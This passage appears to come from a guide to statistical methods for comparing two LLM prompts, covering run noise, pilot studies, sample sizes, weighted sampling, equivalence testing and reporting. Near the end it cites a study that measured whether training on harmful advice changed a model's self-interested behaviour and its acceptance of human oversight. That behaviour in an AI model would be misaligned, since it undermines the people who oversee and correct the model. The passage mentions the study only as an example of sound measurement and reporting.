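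Zhou and colleagues found little benefit from repetition. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems, and on average a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited runs could narrow the confidence interval by at most 14%. These figures are for the scores of single models. Much of the item noise cancels in a difference between two prompts, as it does in the differences between models that Wang measured, so extra runs should help more there than Zhou's figures suggest. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature of 0.3.

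A developer doesn't have to run every text more than once. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) split a fixed budget between running new tasks and repeating some of them, and used disagreement between the repeats to bound the error. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, their intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6% with the same 1,100 outputs.

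### Using a pilot to set the split

A developer rarely knows the run and item variances in advance, but a pilot with at least two runs of each prompt can estimate both. For the F1 lead, the calculation adapts the estimators that Miller and Wang give for accuracy:

1. Run each prompt twice on the pilot texts and compute the influence value of every answer.
2. For each text, average the two values under A and the two under B, and subtract A's average from B's. Square these differences and add them up.
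3. Estimate each prompt's run variance from the texts that its two runs label differently, as in the earlier section on run noise, and add the two variances.
4. Subtract half of the total in step 3 from the total in step 2. (With K runs, subtract 1/K of it.) The remainder is the item variance.

In the three-text version, step 2 would give about 19.0 on average and step 3 about 26.6, which leaves 5.7 for the item variance. Run noise alone would typically shift this estimate by about 4 squared points with two runs on the 500 texts, and by about 1.4 with five runs. The estimate can also be negative, which means the pilot couldn't measure the item variance. The true variance may not be zero, and treating it as zero would put the whole budget into runs.

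Messing tested pilot-based planning on MMLU. After a pilot of 30 questions, the plan was to add questions until the 200 available ran out, then vary the prompt wording. Asking every question three times instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large at the same budget. Each MMLU score measures a single model, so this result agrees with Zhou's and is less informative about comparisons between prompts.

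*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) used a pilot to plan an evaluation on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many mathematics problems from each template. The pilot took 2,560 model calls and the evaluation took 1,600, so a pilot like this is worthwhile only if the developer reuses its estimates for many evaluations. The same paper shows why the pilot should cover many sources, such as different writers. With only 20 templates, going from 5 to 10 problems per template lowers the standard deviation of the score by only about 2%.

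The developer should set the final number of texts after the pilot and stop at that number. Someone who keeps labelling and testing until p falls below 0.05 will eventually get a significant result even if the two prompts are equally good. Some tests allow checking at any time, but in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro they needed about 2.15 times as many questions.

### Positives needed for a precise recall

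Some studies need a precise score for one prompt instead of a comparison. Anglin calculated how many cases give a 95% interval of a chosen width for a proportion such as recall, using the bootstrap with added counts:

| Expected recall | Positives for ±0.10 | Positives for ±0.05 | Positives for ±0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 78 | 320 | 1,282 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 243 | 978 |
| 0.90 | 36 | 138 | 547 |
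| 0.95 | 23 | 78 | 297 |

These are counts of positive texts. If 10% of texts are positive, a study needs a random sample of about 2,430 to get the 243 positives required for ±0.05 at a recall of 0.80. For precision, the same numbers refer to texts that the model labels positive.

Anglin's table does not cover F1, but by the delta method, an interval of ±0.05 around prompt A's F1 takes about 260 positive cases. With 260 positives, the smallest detectable gain from A to B would be about 6.3 points. A test set can therefore be large enough to estimate each prompt's F1 to within ±0.05 but too small to detect a difference of a few points between them.

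### Finding more positives

When positives are rare, random sampling wastes most of the labelling on easy negatives. Enriched sampling includes a larger share of positives, and the developer then weights each text to restore the true prevalence. In the earlier example with 250 positives and 250 negatives, each negative counts as nine at 10% prevalence. Prompt A's 8.3 false alarms then count as 75, lowering its F1 from 0.735 to 0.632, the same as in the random sample.

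Weighting makes a few false alarms very influential. For 500 labelled texts and prompts like A and B, the standard error of the lead is:

| Positives | Negatives | Weight of each negative | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 1 | 5.1 points |
| 150 | 350 | 3.9 | 3.7 points |
| 250 | 250 | 9 | 3.7 points |
| 400 | 100 | 36 | 5.1 points |

Moderately raising the share of positives lowers the standard error by more than a quarter, but raising it to 400 of 500 cases removes the whole benefit. The 100 negatives would then contain only two or three false alarms on which the prompts disagree, and each would move the F1 difference by about 3 points. With so few disagreements, the estimate of the standard error is also unreliable. The best split would be about 200 positives and 300 negatives.

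Finding typical positives without labelling everything is harder. If the developer searches for keywords, the test set will lack positives phrased in unusual ways, and recall will look too high. Filtering with prompt A is worse, because the set would then contain only positives that A finds. A safer method is to filter a large pool with a broad keyword list or a lenient third prompt, then label one random sample of the texts that pass and another of those that don't. Each labelled text's weight is the number of pool texts it represents.

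This method also gives some texts large weights. Suppose the filter passes 1,000 of 10,000 texts, and the developer labels 400 of those and 300 of the 9,000 that failed. Each labeled text that passed has a weight of 2.5, and each one that failed has a weight of 30. If both prompts miss a positive that failed the filter, that miss counts as much as 12 missed positives that passed. A more lenient filter excludes fewer positives, so such cases are rarer.

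The paired tests still work if each text keeps its weight when the test swaps the prompts' answers. For the bootstrap, the developer should redraw each sampled group separately.

### What a non-significant result permits

Prompt B's lead is not significant, but that does not show the prompts are equally good. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects language models used as judges, makes the same point about its own data. On three of its four tasks, 36 of 68 comparisons were too small to detect an effect of the reported size, so a small estimate was not evidence of a small effect.

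The developer needs an equivalence test to claim that two prompts perform alike. The developer first fixes a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The prompts count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the lead lies entirely inside that margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 0.05 level. For prompt B, the interval runs from −3.6 to +13.4 points, so the data support equivalence only for a margin of at least 13.4 points, which is too wide to be useful.

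Showing that two prompts are equivalent takes at least as much data as detecting a difference. If A and B were truly equal and disagreed as often as in the example, a study would need about 450 positives to have 80% power to show that they are within 5 points of each other, and about 1,260 to show that they are within 3 points.

Kaplan's October 2026 study shows how to report comparisons that detect no change. It measures whether further training changes a model's tendencies, such as accepting human oversight. For each comparison without a detectable change, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. On a test of self-interested behaviour, a reasoning model trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful stayed within ±3 percentage points of a version trained only on correct advice. For several other comparisons, the 30 independent questions could not rule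 out a change of 5 points, and Kaplan says only that the test detected no change.

The study also shows two limits of equivalence claims. First, Kaplan used ±5 points as a reference but acknowledges not fixing it before the measurements, and a margin chosen after seeing the data can always be made wide enough to include the result. Reporting the range itself partly avoids this problem, since readers can apply their own margin. Second, a finding of equivalence applies only to the tested conditions. With its reasoning switched off, the same model scored 30 points lower than the version trained on correct advice. Two prompts that are equivalent at one setting may likewise differ at another.

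### What to report

Readers can check a claim about two prompts only if the paper gives them the means. The table lists what they need, with the running example's values:

| Fact | Running example | What it lets readers do |
|---|---|---|
| Counts for each run | A: 30 true positives, 15 false alarms, 20 misses; B: 33, 14, 17 | Recompute F1, its interval and other measures |
| Gold label and every answer for each text | 500 rows, with one column per prompt and run | Run their own paired test and count discordant texts |
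| Number of runs and how they were combined | One run per prompt | Separate run noise from item noise, if there are at least two runs |
| Unit of resampling | The text, or the writer if writers supplied several texts | Check whether the test treated related texts as independent |
| Number of prompts tried | Every draft scored on these texts, not just A and B | Correct for the choice of the best |
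| Sampling method and weights | Random sample, 10% positive | Recompute F1 for their own prevalence |
| Smallest gain of interest, or equivalence margin | Fixed before the runs | Interpret a result that is not significant |

The second row matters most, because readers can recompute the counts and most of the tests from the answers to individual texts. Wang asks the people who run leaderboards to publish such results, ideally with several answers per question. Zhou and colleagues did this for their programming study, so anyone can reanalyse its 15,840 runs. Even when the texts are confidential, as clinical notes are, researchers can usually publish the labels and answers with a code number for each text and each writer.
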